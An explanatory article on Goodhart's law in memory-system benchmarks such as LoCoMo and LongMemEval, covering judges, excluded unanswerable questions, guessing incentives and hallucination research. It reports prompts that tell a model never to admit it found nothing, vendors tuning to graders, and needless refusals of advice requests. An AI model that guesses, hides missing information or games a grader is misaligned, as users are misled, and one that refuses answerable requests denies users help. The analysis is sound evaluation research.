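# Goodhart's law in the evaluation of AI memory systems

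## What memory benchmarks measure and how a score can part from it

An AI memory system is software that stores what a user has said to a chatbot, or facts drawn from it, and supplies the relevant parts in a later session to the language model that writes the chatbot's replies. The model works only from the text it is given, which has a maximum length, and nothing carries over to the next session unless other software brings it back. Companies that make memory systems advertise them with scores on a few public benchmarks, chiefly LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

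A memory benchmark is a fixed set of conversations with questions about them, and the score is roughly the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. Buyers care more broadly about whether the system will remember their own conversations accurately and say so when it has no answer. People use the score as a measurable proxy for this. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse measure once people optimise for it.

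### One fact through four steps

A memory system writes, stores and retrieves information, and answers questions with it. Researchers divide this process slightly differently. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages (indexing, retrieval and reading), while *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats updating old memories as a separate operation.

One LoCoMo conversation is a long chat between two invented speakers, Caroline and Melanie. *LoCoMo*, a documentation page for the benchmark-running toolkit EvalScope, includes this question about the chat: "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" The correct answer is 7 May 2023, and the evidence is a single message in a session dated 8 May 2023.

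In the write step, a language model reads the session and extracts what seems worth keeping, for instance "Caroline went to an LGBTQ support group on 7 May 2023". The model has to work out the date, because the visit came a day before the conversation. If it saved a word like "yesterday" and dropped the session's date, no later step could recover the date of the visit. Some systems skip extraction and save the conversation word for word. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts generally lowered accuracy, except on questions that combine several sessions.

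The store step keeps the fact and reconciles it with whatever comes later. If Caroline moves to a different group in August, the system has to add the new fact without destroying the old one. When Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants by hand in August 2024, ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record facts the user mentioned only in passing. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) points out that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

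Retrieval begins when the question arrives, perhaps months later. The system ranks its stored items, usually by how similar they are to the question in wording or meaning, and passes on the top k, where k is a small number. In the answer step, a language model receives those k items, the question, and an answer prompt, which is the instructions for writing the reply. If every step has worked, the model writes "7 May 2023".

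Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at MemTensor, a company with a memory product of its own, write the whole chain as one formula. With D for the dialogue and q for the question,

answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q)

where E extracts memories, U updates them, R retrieves and A answers. A benchmark compares only the final answer with the correct one. If the two differ, as Chen and colleagues stress, the score gives no clue whether the system never recorded the fact, recorded it wrongly, failed to update it, or had it to hand and wrote something else.

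### The two benchmarks

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Language models wrote the conversations from character descriptions and timelines of events, and human annotators checked and edited them. An early release had 50 conversations, so older papers give a count of 7,512 questions. The file in use today has ten, which the lead author, posting as adymaharana on the project's GitHub page, said were the longest. They are not long by current standards. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) reports an average of 27 sessions and about 17,390 tokens (words or pieces of words).

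The ten conversations come with 1,986 questions, which *H-Mem+* (2026) divides as follows.

| Category | Questions | What a correct answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | One fact from one place in the conversation |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several messages or sessions, put together |
| Temporal | 321 | Dates and the order of events |
| Open-domain | 96 | The conversation plus general knowledge |
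| Adversarial | 446 | Recognising that the conversation supports no answer |

The data file numbers the categories, and papers name them differently. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) calls category 4, which has 841 questions, single-hop. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) calls those 841 questions open-domain and uses multi-hop for the category of 96. A "multi-hop score" can therefore cover 282 questions in one paper and 96 different questions in another.

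The same paper disputes that the adversarial questions are unanswerable, probably because it misreads the data. It takes their reference answers to be ordinary statements such as "self-care is important", which would make the category a test of wordiness. But the file has a separate field for an "adversarial answer", and the quoted phrases look like the false answers that these questions invite. EvalScope describes LoCoMo's own scoring rule for the category as a check for refusal, and *H-Mem+* also counts correct refusals. Many published LoCoMo scores leave the category out.

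LongMemEval came a year later and simulates a person talking to an assistant, whereas LoCoMo simulates two friends talking. Its 500 questions cover five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and abstaining. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft about a thousand questions of each type from invented user biographies. Human experts rewrote or discarded most of them, and about 5% survived. The team then hid the evidence in chats about something else, so a user might reveal having bought a car by asking about insurance. They surrounded these evidence sessions with unrelated ones, half simulated and half from public collections of chatbot conversations. In the S version, the one most often quoted, each question has its own history of about 115,000 tokens. In the M version, each history has 500 sessions and about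 1.5 million tokens.

*ContextFact* (2026) breaks down the S version by question type: 133 multi-session, 133 temporal, 78 on updated knowledge, 70 on something the user said, 56 on something the assistant said, and 30 on preferences. These add up to 500 and include the abstention questions, because Wu and colleagues made those by taking 30 questions and changing each so that it assumed something false. Abstention questions are 6% of the total, so a system that never abstained could still score 94%.

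### From question to mark

In a LongMemEval run, the harness, which is the code that feeds the benchmark to a system and computes the score, sends the system the history one session at a time, in date order. In one session, the user mentions listening to audiobooks on their commute, which takes 45 minutes each way. After the last session, the harness sends the question "How long is my commute to work?" Suppose the system replies that the commute takes three quarters of an hour in each direction. The harness then gives the question, the reply and the answer key, "45 minutes each way", to a second language model, called the judge. The judge returns yes or no, and the end-to-end accuracy is the share of questions that get a yes.

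LoCoMo's original scoring uses F1, which measures how many words a reply and the answer key have in common, rather than a judge. On the support-group question, the correct reply "Caroline went on 7 May 2023" gets an F1 of only 0.67 because half its words are not in the key. The wrong reply "8 May 2023" also gets 0.67 because it shares two of three words with the key. A judge can tell these replies apart, which is why most recent work uses one on LoCoMo too.

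A judge is also lenient in its own ways, some of them deliberate. Wu and colleagues instruct theirs to accept 19 days when the key says 18, and to accept a reply that mentions an outdated fact if it also gives the updated one. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 30 questions of each type and found at least 97% agreement overall, though agreement was 27 out of 30 on abstention questions answered by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge also never receives the history, so it cannot distinguish a remembered answer from a lucky guess.

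A score reported as "95% on LongMemEval" could be either retrieval recall or end-to-end accuracy, so a reader should check which one it is. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the right stored passage is among the top k that the system retrieved. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require generating or grading answers. It is usually higher than end-to-end accuracy, since a system can find the right passage and still get the answer wrong.

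Raising recall often raises accuracy. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, retrieving ten exchanges instead of five raised recall from 0.644 to 0.784 and GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.657 to 0.720. When whole sessions were retrieved instead of single exchanges, the same increase from five to ten raised recall from 0.732 to 0.862, but accuracy fell from 0.714 to 0.700. The extra sessions contained more of the evidence but also much more text to read. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o exactly the right sessions, changing the formatting and the reading instructions changed accuracy by about ten points.

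A looser definition of successful retrieval opens a wider gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, describe a LongMemEval question about how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The user ordered it on 5 February and received it on 10 February, and mentioned the two dates in different sessions. The search found the order but missed the arrival. This counted as a hit under a rule that accepts any one piece of evidence, but the system went on to talk about selling an old tripod. The paper's totals show the same pattern. With the store, answering model and judge held fixed, A-Mem's retrieval method found marked evidence on 82.2% of questions and Mem0's on only 64.8%, yet judged accuracy was 68.6% for A-Mem and 72.4% for Mem0. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which came first on both measures, so the two measures can agree,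 but neither can substitute for the other.

### Honesty, calibration and abstention

End-to-end accuracy counts right answers. Three further properties decide whether a user can rely on the rest.

For a memory system, honesty in the narrow sense means asserting only what the stored record supports and saying so when it supports nothing. In the shutter release example, suppose the system has the order date but not the arrival date. An honest reply would be "You ordered it on 5 February, and I have no record of when it came." The judge would mark that reply wrong and would accept "It took five days", which happens to be true but which the record doesn't support.

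Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A system that puts 90% confidence on 200 answers is well calibrated if about 180 of them are correct, and overconfident if 130 are. The confidence may be a number or a phrase such as "I think" or "definitely", and the user relies on it to decide which answers to check.

Abstention means declining to answer because the information is missing or too uncertain. In one LongMemEval example, a user talks about a 10-gallon fish tank and a 20-gallon one, then asks how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank. The correct reply is that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank, and any number would be a fabrication.

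People mostly ask a memory system about things they have forgotten themselves, so its mistakes are hard for them to catch. If the system gives no answer, they can look elsewhere, but a false answer gives them no reason to. Du argues that stale or invented recall can be worse than none, and gives the example of a medical assistant, where missing an allergy record could be life-threatening.

Abstention needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a system that finds nothing will refuse many questions and so score well on abstention. *H-Mem+* compared eight systems on LoCoMo, and the older system H-Mem had the most correct refusals, 396 out of 446. It also had by far the lowest F1 on answerable questions, about 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the best system.

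### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 piece on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant real regularities, which can still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Similarly, a link between LoCoMo scores and good memory might be real among systems whose makers had never seen LoCoMo, but it might not survive once they all tune for it.

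The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), credit the modern formulation to a 1996 work by Hoskin.

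Neither sentence explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. A developer tries twenty settings on LoCoMo and ships the best scorer, which is partly the best and partly the luckiest.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values, the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A developer keeps raising k until it exceeds the number of sessions in the conversation, at which point recall is perfect and the search has done nothing.
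- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. A developer rewrites the answer prompt so that replies list every plausible candidate, and the judge finds the right one among them, although the memory is exactly what it was.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A vendor who knows that buyers sort products by one score adds special rules for the test questions its product still fails.

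The four kinds often occur together, and they are easy to assign too quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of AI evaluation, treats them as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because identifying the kind behind a suspicious score takes evidence of the mechanism that produced it.

### The simplest case in numbers

Regressional Goodhart is the only one of the four with a short exact formula. Suppose that score = ability + error, that the error is independent of ability, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then, for a system with a given score,

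expected ability above average = (score above average) × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues give a proof. The fraction is always below one whenever there is any error, so the best guess about a high scorer's ability lies closer to the average than its score does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone: the tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as they are tall.

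Suppose the average score is 70, with a standard deviation of 8 points for ability and 6 for error. The variances are 64 and 36, so ability accounts for 64/100, or 0.64, of the variance in scores. A system that scores 90 is 20 points above average, but its expected ability is 12.8 points above average, so the best estimate of its true level is 82.8. The other 7.2 points are attributed to error, which includes everything other than memory that affected the score.

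Some of that luck comes from the size of the test. If a system would get 80% of all such questions right, its score on a random 500 of them will have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A lenient judge or errors in the answer key, such as those in LoCoMo's, add more.

The fraction shrinks when systems are close in ability, as they tend to be at the top of a leaderboard. If the error stays at 6 points but the standard deviation of ability is only 3, the variance is 9 for ability and 36 for error, so the fraction is 0.2. A system that scores 5 points above its rivals' average is then probably about 1 point better than they are.

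In this model, a higher score always means more ability on average, though the gain is smaller than it seems. Gao and colleagues infer from this that if true quality falls while the score rises, either the errors do not fit the model's assumptions or one of the other three mechanisms is involved.

The assumption most likely to fail for memory systems is that error and ability are independent. If the judge rewards guesses, a system that honestly abstains loses points, so error tends to be high where ability is low. The fraction then becomes (var(ability) + cov) / (var(ability) + var(error) + 2cov), where cov is the covariance of ability and error, which is negative here. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that with normal distributions, optimizing the score still improves the goal as long as ability varies more than error. If error varies more, for example with variances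 of 36 for ability and 64 for error and a covariance of −40, the fraction is −4/20, or −0.2. Among such systems, one that scores 10 points above average is probably 2 points below average in ability.

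## Unanswerable questions and the instruction never to say "not found"

A memory system that abstains when it finds nothing can often raise its score by guessing instead, without any improvement to its memory. Adding one line to the answer prompt can be enough. Unanswerable questions penalize guessing, since every guess at one of them is wrong, but most published LoCoMo scores exclude them.

One such question in LongMemEval is "What did I bake for my uncle's birthday party?" In the history, the user bakes for a niece's birthday and never mentions baking for an uncle. According to its results pages, the memory system Hindsight replied that it had no record of baking for an uncle's party, but that the user had made a lemon blueberry cake for a niece's. The judge accepted this. LongMemEval has a separate judge prompt for these questions, which *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reprints. Under that prompt,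 the judge checks only whether the reply recognises the question as unanswerable, and the reply may add related information. If Hindsight had answered "a lemon blueberry cake", the judge should have marked it wrong, but the user might well have believed it.

### How LoCoMo lost 446 questions

Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 (22.5%) are adversarial. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested the memory system their company sells on the other 1,540. They explained that the adversarial questions had no reference answers and that systems were expected to recognise them as unanswerable.

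Other vendors do the same. *MemForest* (2026) cites the lines of code showing that Mem0's public harness runs only categories 1 to 4 and that the harness for EverMemOS, another memory system, filters out category 5. Memori Labs' *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments* gives comparability with other published results as the reason for leaving it out. Research papers often omit it too. *HEAMS* (2026), a broad evaluation of memory systems, does not score the category, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* ignores it because it lacks reference answers. The practice sustains itself because anyone who includes the category gets a total that few others can compare with their own.

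By 2026, Mem0's descriptions of LoCoMo also omitted the unanswerable questions. Its *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* presents the benchmark as 1,540 questions in four categories, and its evaluation documentation lists the same four. A reader who relied on these descriptions would not learn that LoCoMo tests abstention.

Leaving out the unanswerable questions raises some systems' scores and lowers others'. CortexDB, another vendor, advertises 86.9% on the four answerable categories and discloses that it scores 81.2% on all five, which implies about 61% on the unanswerable questions. Hebb Mind shows the opposite pattern in its LoCoMo comparison with Mem0. It scores 73.8% on the four answerable categories, 88.3% on the unanswerable questions and 77.0% overall, and its developers acknowledge that the unanswerable questions raise the total. CortexDB leads Hebb Mind by 13 points without those questions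 and by 4 with them. The two vendors used different judges, so neither gap is a clean comparison, but the choice of questions changes the gap by 9 points.

### The case for leaving them out

The most common defence for excluding the category is that its reference answers are missing. Zep, a competitor of Mem0, says both companies excluded it for this reason. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), which promotes a different kind of evaluation, reports that 444 of the 446 reference answers are empty and concludes that a correct refusal scores the same as a fabrication.

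LoCoMo scores its 446 unanswerable questions by checking whether the reply is a refusal, as *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) also notes. A refusal is the correct response to all of them, so they don't need separate reference answers. Missing reference answers would matter if a harness compared each reply with an empty string. Chhikara and colleagues named refusal as the correct response when they explained why they had dropped this category. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) follows the original protocol and runs all five categories.

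CortexDB argues more convincingly that whether a system refuses depends more on its answer prompt than on its memory, and that the scores are therefore not comparable. The prompts do differ. The one that supermemory (2026) prints for its LongMemEval run tells the model to reply "I don't know" or explain what is missing if the context is insufficient. The prompt that Chhikara and colleagues print for LoCoMo has no instruction for that case. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* makes a related argument. The AI company Writer had found, in a study that included Zep's product, that memory systems made models more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs. Zep replies that Writer borrowed LoCoMo answer prompts, which tell the model to answer solely from the memories, and that much of the effect was the model following this instruction.

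But the answer prompt also affects the answerable questions, as the ten-point difference that Wu and colleagues found on LongMemEval shows, so dependence on the prompt is not a reason to exclude only the unanswerable ones. The remedy is to give every system the same prompt, as *MemForest* does for the 446 questions, which it reports separately. On these, a rival system, MemoryOS, came first with all three language models tested. The result is more credible because *MemForest* was introducing a competing system.

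Zep's article also describes LoCoMo as a benchmark built so that the answer is in memory. This is true of the 1,540 questions that vendors kept. The prompts were fitted to the test after the unanswerable questions had been removed.

*The Sleeping Agent*, which compares ways of compressing conversations, excludes the category for a different reason. It argues that the refusal rule rewards a system for deleting content and mixes the quality of its memory with the calibration of its replies. The objection is sound for a single total score, but reporting refusals separately alongside accuracy would address it.

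*REMem* (2026), which introduces a memory system of the same name, counts refusals on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions.

| System | Refusals | Unanswerable questions refused | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 954 | 83.6% | 38.9% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 8.1% | 40.0% |
| REMem | 344 | 56.8% | 73.3% |

Graphiti and Mem0 had similar judged accuracy on LoCoMo, at 52.5% and 49.7%, but those figures don't show how different their errors were. Mem0 answered about 410 of the 446 unanswerable questions when it should have refused, which would mislead users. Graphiti refused most of the unanswerable questions but also about 580 that had an answer, which would frustrate users. REMem did best on the combined measure, in a comparison run by its own developers.

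### The Mem0 prompt

Developers of memory systems have repeated a claim that Mem0's evaluation prompt told the model not to admit that it had found nothing. The instruction exists, but it is unclear whether a published benchmark run used it.

The wording appears in Qin Liu's *Mem0: How Three Prompts Created a Viral AI Memory Layer*, an article about the prompts in Mem0's software library. One prompt, MEMORY_ANSWER_PROMPT, instructs the model on how to answer a user from retrieved memories. If the model finds nothing relevant, it should "make sure you don't say no information is found" and give a general response instead. Liu, a software engineer at the database company MyScale, approved of this as a way to keep the user's experience smooth. The article was online by November 2024, about five months before Mem0 published its LoCoMo results.

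Chhikara and colleagues print a different LoCoMo prompt in their appendix. It instructs the model to look for direct evidence, prefer the most recent memory when two conflict, turn phrases such as "last year" into dates, and answer in fewer than five or six words. It has no instruction for or against saying that the memories hold no answer, but its last step calls for a specific answer.

*Proposal*, Penfield's short outline of a better memory benchmark, criticises how vendors test their systems but does not quote the instruction. The charge that Mem0 used the instruction to raise a benchmark score therefore rests on second-hand reports and should carry little weight. Mem0's evaluation documentation does not address the charge. The low refusal rate in *REMem* is not good evidence for it, because the methods there were apparently told to reply "no information available" when they could not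 answer.

The instruction can make a product more useful. If a user asks for restaurant suggestions and the memory contains nothing about food, general suggestions are more helpful than a notice that the search failed. But the instruction also applies when a user asks what they baked for their uncle and the memory has no record of it. A general response then avoids the question at best, and a model that isn't supposed to admit it found nothing may well invent an answer. A benchmark with no unanswerable questions would measure the instruction's benefit but miss this harm.

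### What guessing earns on LongMemEval

Emergence AI, which has its own agent memory system, measured how much a guesser can score with no memory at all. *Emergence is The New New State of the Art in Agent Memory* (Pickett, Haley and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 86% on LongMemEval's S version and includes two baselines.

The first baseline replied "I don't know" to every question and scored 5.8%, or 29 of the 500 questions, one fewer than the 30 abstention questions. The other, called Best Guess, gave a language model each question without the history and asked for the most likely answer. It scored 18.8%, or 94 questions. When asked who graduated first, second and third among Emma, Rachel and Alex, it correctly guessed that they had graduated in that order.

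Best Guess scored highest on questions about time (25.6%) and lowest on questions that combine several sessions (10.5%). The graduation example suggests one reason it did better on time, which is that questions about the order of events often list the possible answers, so the guesser only has to put them in order. CortexDB's comparison table includes a similar baseline, a model that receives only the question and a system message, which scored 22.8%.

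The baseline that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements about the user. Best Guess makes as many as 406 but scores 13 points higher. Deducting a sixth of a point for each wrong answer would be enough to put the "I don't know" baseline ahead.

These baselines also suggest how much a real system could gain by guessing. Best Guess was right on about 20% of the answerable questions. If a developer made a system guess on 100 answerable questions where it would have abstained, and it guessed about as well as Best Guess, it would get about 20 of them right. That would add 4 percentage points to its score on a 500-question test without it remembering anything more. The gain would probably be larger, since retrieval often returns something close to the answer.

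### The break-even rule

Whether guessing pays depends on the marking scheme. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer loses w. If p is the chance that the system's answer is right, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × w = p(1 + w) − w

Answering is the better choice when this is more than a, which means when

p > (a + w) / (1 + w)

Under right-or-wrong marking, a system gets no credit for abstaining on an answerable question (a = 0) and loses nothing for a mistake (w = 0). The threshold for answering is therefore zero, so a system with a 1% chance of being right should answer. Language models in general face the same incentive when tests are marked this way.

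A test that awards one point for a correct answer can make abstention the better choice below a confidence level t by giving no points for abstaining (a = 0) and deducting w = t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is a third of a point for a threshold of 25%, one point for 50%, and nine points for 90%.

A small reward for abstaining does not always discourage guessing. Penfield proposes a score of 0.10 for "I don't know" on a question that has an answer (a = 0.1) and 0 for a wrong answer (w = 0). Under these scores, guessing is better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 10%. Best Guess, which scores 20% on answerable questions, would still gain by guessing.

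Unanswerable questions discourage guessing even when wrong answers lose no points. The questions aren't labeled, so the system has to estimate u, the chance that a question is unanswerable. Abstaining scores u on average, so a = u. With no deduction, answering scores higher only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than u. A system that has searched thoroughly and found nothing should estimate a fairly high u and a low p, so it should abstain. Without unanswerable questions, u is always zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

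The proportion of unanswerable questions also affects how much a system can score by always abstaining. On LongMemEval it can score at most 6%, which blind guessing easily beats. On the full LoCoMo it could score 22.5%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a test has 470 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones, the same split as LongMemEval. System A abstains when it is unsure. Its developer then adds an instruction to always answer, which the system follows on all but three questions. Of the 100 answerable questions it used to abstain on, it now gets 30 right and 70 wrong.

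| | System A | System A told always to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 350 | 380 |
| Answerable: wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Answerable: abstained | 100 | 0 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 27 | 3 |
| Unanswerable: answered, so wrong | 3 | 27 |
| Wrong answers in total | 23 | 117 |
| Score on all 500 questions | 75.4% | 76.6% |
| Score without the unanswerable questions | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| Score on all 500, minus ⅓ point per wrong answer | 73.9% | 68.8% |

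The instruction gains 30 points on the answerable questions and loses 24 on the unanswerable ones. The net gain of 6 raises the score by 1.2 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers grows fivefold. The share of the system's answers that are wrong rises from about one in sixteen to nearly one in four, and users cannot tell from the replies which ones to doubt. This is causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the developer has raised the score without improving the system's memory.

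Excluding the unanswerable questions removes the 24 lost points and raises the gain to 6.4 percentage points. A developer who reported only this figure could describe the change as a clear improvement. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer puts the original system 5 percentage points ahead.

The break-even rule explains the reversal. The instruction turned 124 abstentions into answers, and 24 of those questions were unanswerable, so u is 24/124, or 19%. Of the 124 new answers, 30 are right, or 24%. This is above 19%, so guessing raises the score when wrong answers carry no deduction. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer raises the threshold to about 40%, and guessing then lowers the score.

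The result also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose the system behaves the same way on each kind of question, but 22.5% of the test is unanswerable, as in the full LoCoMo. The instruction would then lower the score from 78.0% to 64.9%, even with no deduction for wrong answers. It starts to lower this system's score when about 7.4% of the questions are unanswerable. LongMemEval's 6% is slightly below that level, but LoCoMo's 22.5% would be more than enough if people included those questions.

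### When the refusal is the mistake

Some refusals are errors, and correcting them helps the user as well as the score. *REMem* examined 100 of its system's wrong answers on LoCoMo and found that 18 were refusals even though the system had retrieved the evidence.

*How I took LongMemEval oracle from 62% to 82.8%*, by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, describes another kind of needless refusal. The author develops MnemoPay, which provides memory and payments for AI agents, and tested it on the oracle version of the benchmark, in which the system receives only the sessions that contain the evidence. The system had been stuck at 60% on the 30 preference questions, and the developer read the 12 failures and found that 9 were refusals. For example, when asked for tips for a trip to Tokyo, the system replied that the history contained no tips about Tokyo.

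A user who asks for tips wants new ones that fit what the system knows about them, so no earlier session has to contain the advice itself. In one LongMemEval preference question, which Hindsight displays with its answer key, the user complains about their phone's battery life and asks for advice. The key describes a reply that builds on the portable power bank the user mentioned buying. Emergence AI's "I don't know" baseline scored 0% on preference questions, as expected if none of them calls for abstention.

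In a new paragraph of the system prompt, the developer told the model to classify each question before answering. For a factual question, the model was to answer strictly from the context and refuse if the fact was absent. For a request for advice, it was to use what the context revealed about the user and never refuse on the grounds that the history contained no such advice. The preference score rose from 60% to 80% (18 questions to 24), and the overall score rose from 81.4% to 82.8%.

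This instruction is much narrower than one that forbids the model to say it found nothing. It removes refusals where they are never correct and explicitly keeps them for missing facts. The change is a real improvement if the new replies are mostly good and the system still abstains on unanswerable questions as often as before. The six extra preference questions are only weak evidence that the new replies are good, because the developer wrote the instruction after reading failures from the same 30 questions.

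The post gives no figure for the second condition. The overall gain of 1.4 points is seven questions, six of them from the preference category, so the rest of the test improved by a net one question. Almost nothing else may have changed, or the system could have answered more freely, gaining six factual questions and losing five abstention questions. A breakdown by question type would not show which happened, because LongMemEval includes the abstention questions in the other types. The uncle's birthday question, for example, counts as a question about something the user said in a single session.

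The post would have needed to report the number of correct abstentions on the 30 unanswerable questions before and after the change. In the worked example, that number fell from 27 to 3. If it had stayed at 27, the developer could fairly have claimed that the new prompt removed only needless refusals.

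## Language models graded only right or wrong

Like memory benchmarks, most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Researchers have studied this effect more closely in language models than in memory systems. They have trained the same model under different rewards, and since late 2025 one public leaderboard has deducted points for wrong answers.

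*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training leads language models to produce hallucinations, which it defines as plausible but false statements, and why later training fails to remove them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose models have this problem, and their explanation puts part of the responsibility on the people who design benchmarks and run leaderboards.

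### How errors arise in pretraining

A language model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, then uses the model to sort them. Any statement to which the model gives a probability above a fixed cutoff counts as true. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

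error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

The fraction compares how many plausible statements of each kind exist, and δ measures how far off the model's total probability is for statements above the cutoff. Both are usually small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because while δ is large, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the text better. A model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones will therefore also write many false ones.

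Models can't reliably sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday, so the model depends on having seen the date in its training text, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

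A finished product does not have to make these errors. A program that answered only from a fixed table of questions and answers or a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain in the same way.

Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for responses people prefer, can also make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The plots cover only one model and do not show what in the reinforcement learning stage caused the change.

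### Why right-or-wrong marking keeps them alive

When answers are graded only right or wrong, a model gains by answering at any confidence above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one always signals when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on every test graded this way, so a developer who selects versions by score will pick it.

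The argument also covers models that search for information before they answer, as memory systems do.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These nine include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a reply of fair quality that contains a hallucination. The sample is small, but developers widely used these benchmarks to compare models.

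Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests of hallucination would help, because a model that does well on them would still lose points everywhere else. They propose changing the main benchmarks by adding a confidence target to each question. The question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would state the matching deduction for a mistake, t/(1 − t) points. (They give the penalty for a 75% target as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.)

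Some school examinations already deduct points for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the confidence target. A single model can then adjust its caution to each question and do best at every target. When the target is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on which target the examiner chose.

This argument about incentives proves that guessing raises the score, but measuring how far models actually move toward guessing requires data.

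### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
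| Share of attempted answers that were right | 46% | 24% |
| Score if each wrong answer loses one point | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones than OpenAI's newer model. If both models could answer the same questions correctly when they tried, the difference came from o4-mini's greater willingness to answer. The comparison cannot establish this, since the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI had an interest in showing its newer model as the more honest one. It does show that two models with nearly equal accuracy can behave very differently.

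### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran a controlled comparison. They started from one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained copies of it by reinforcement learning. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also had to give its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and received

reward = c − (q − c)²

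where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence earns −0.81. With 10% confidence, the wrong answer loses only 0.01.

The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence, much as it would after a memory search that missed something. The researchers then tested the copies on similar questions and on six other benchmarks. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

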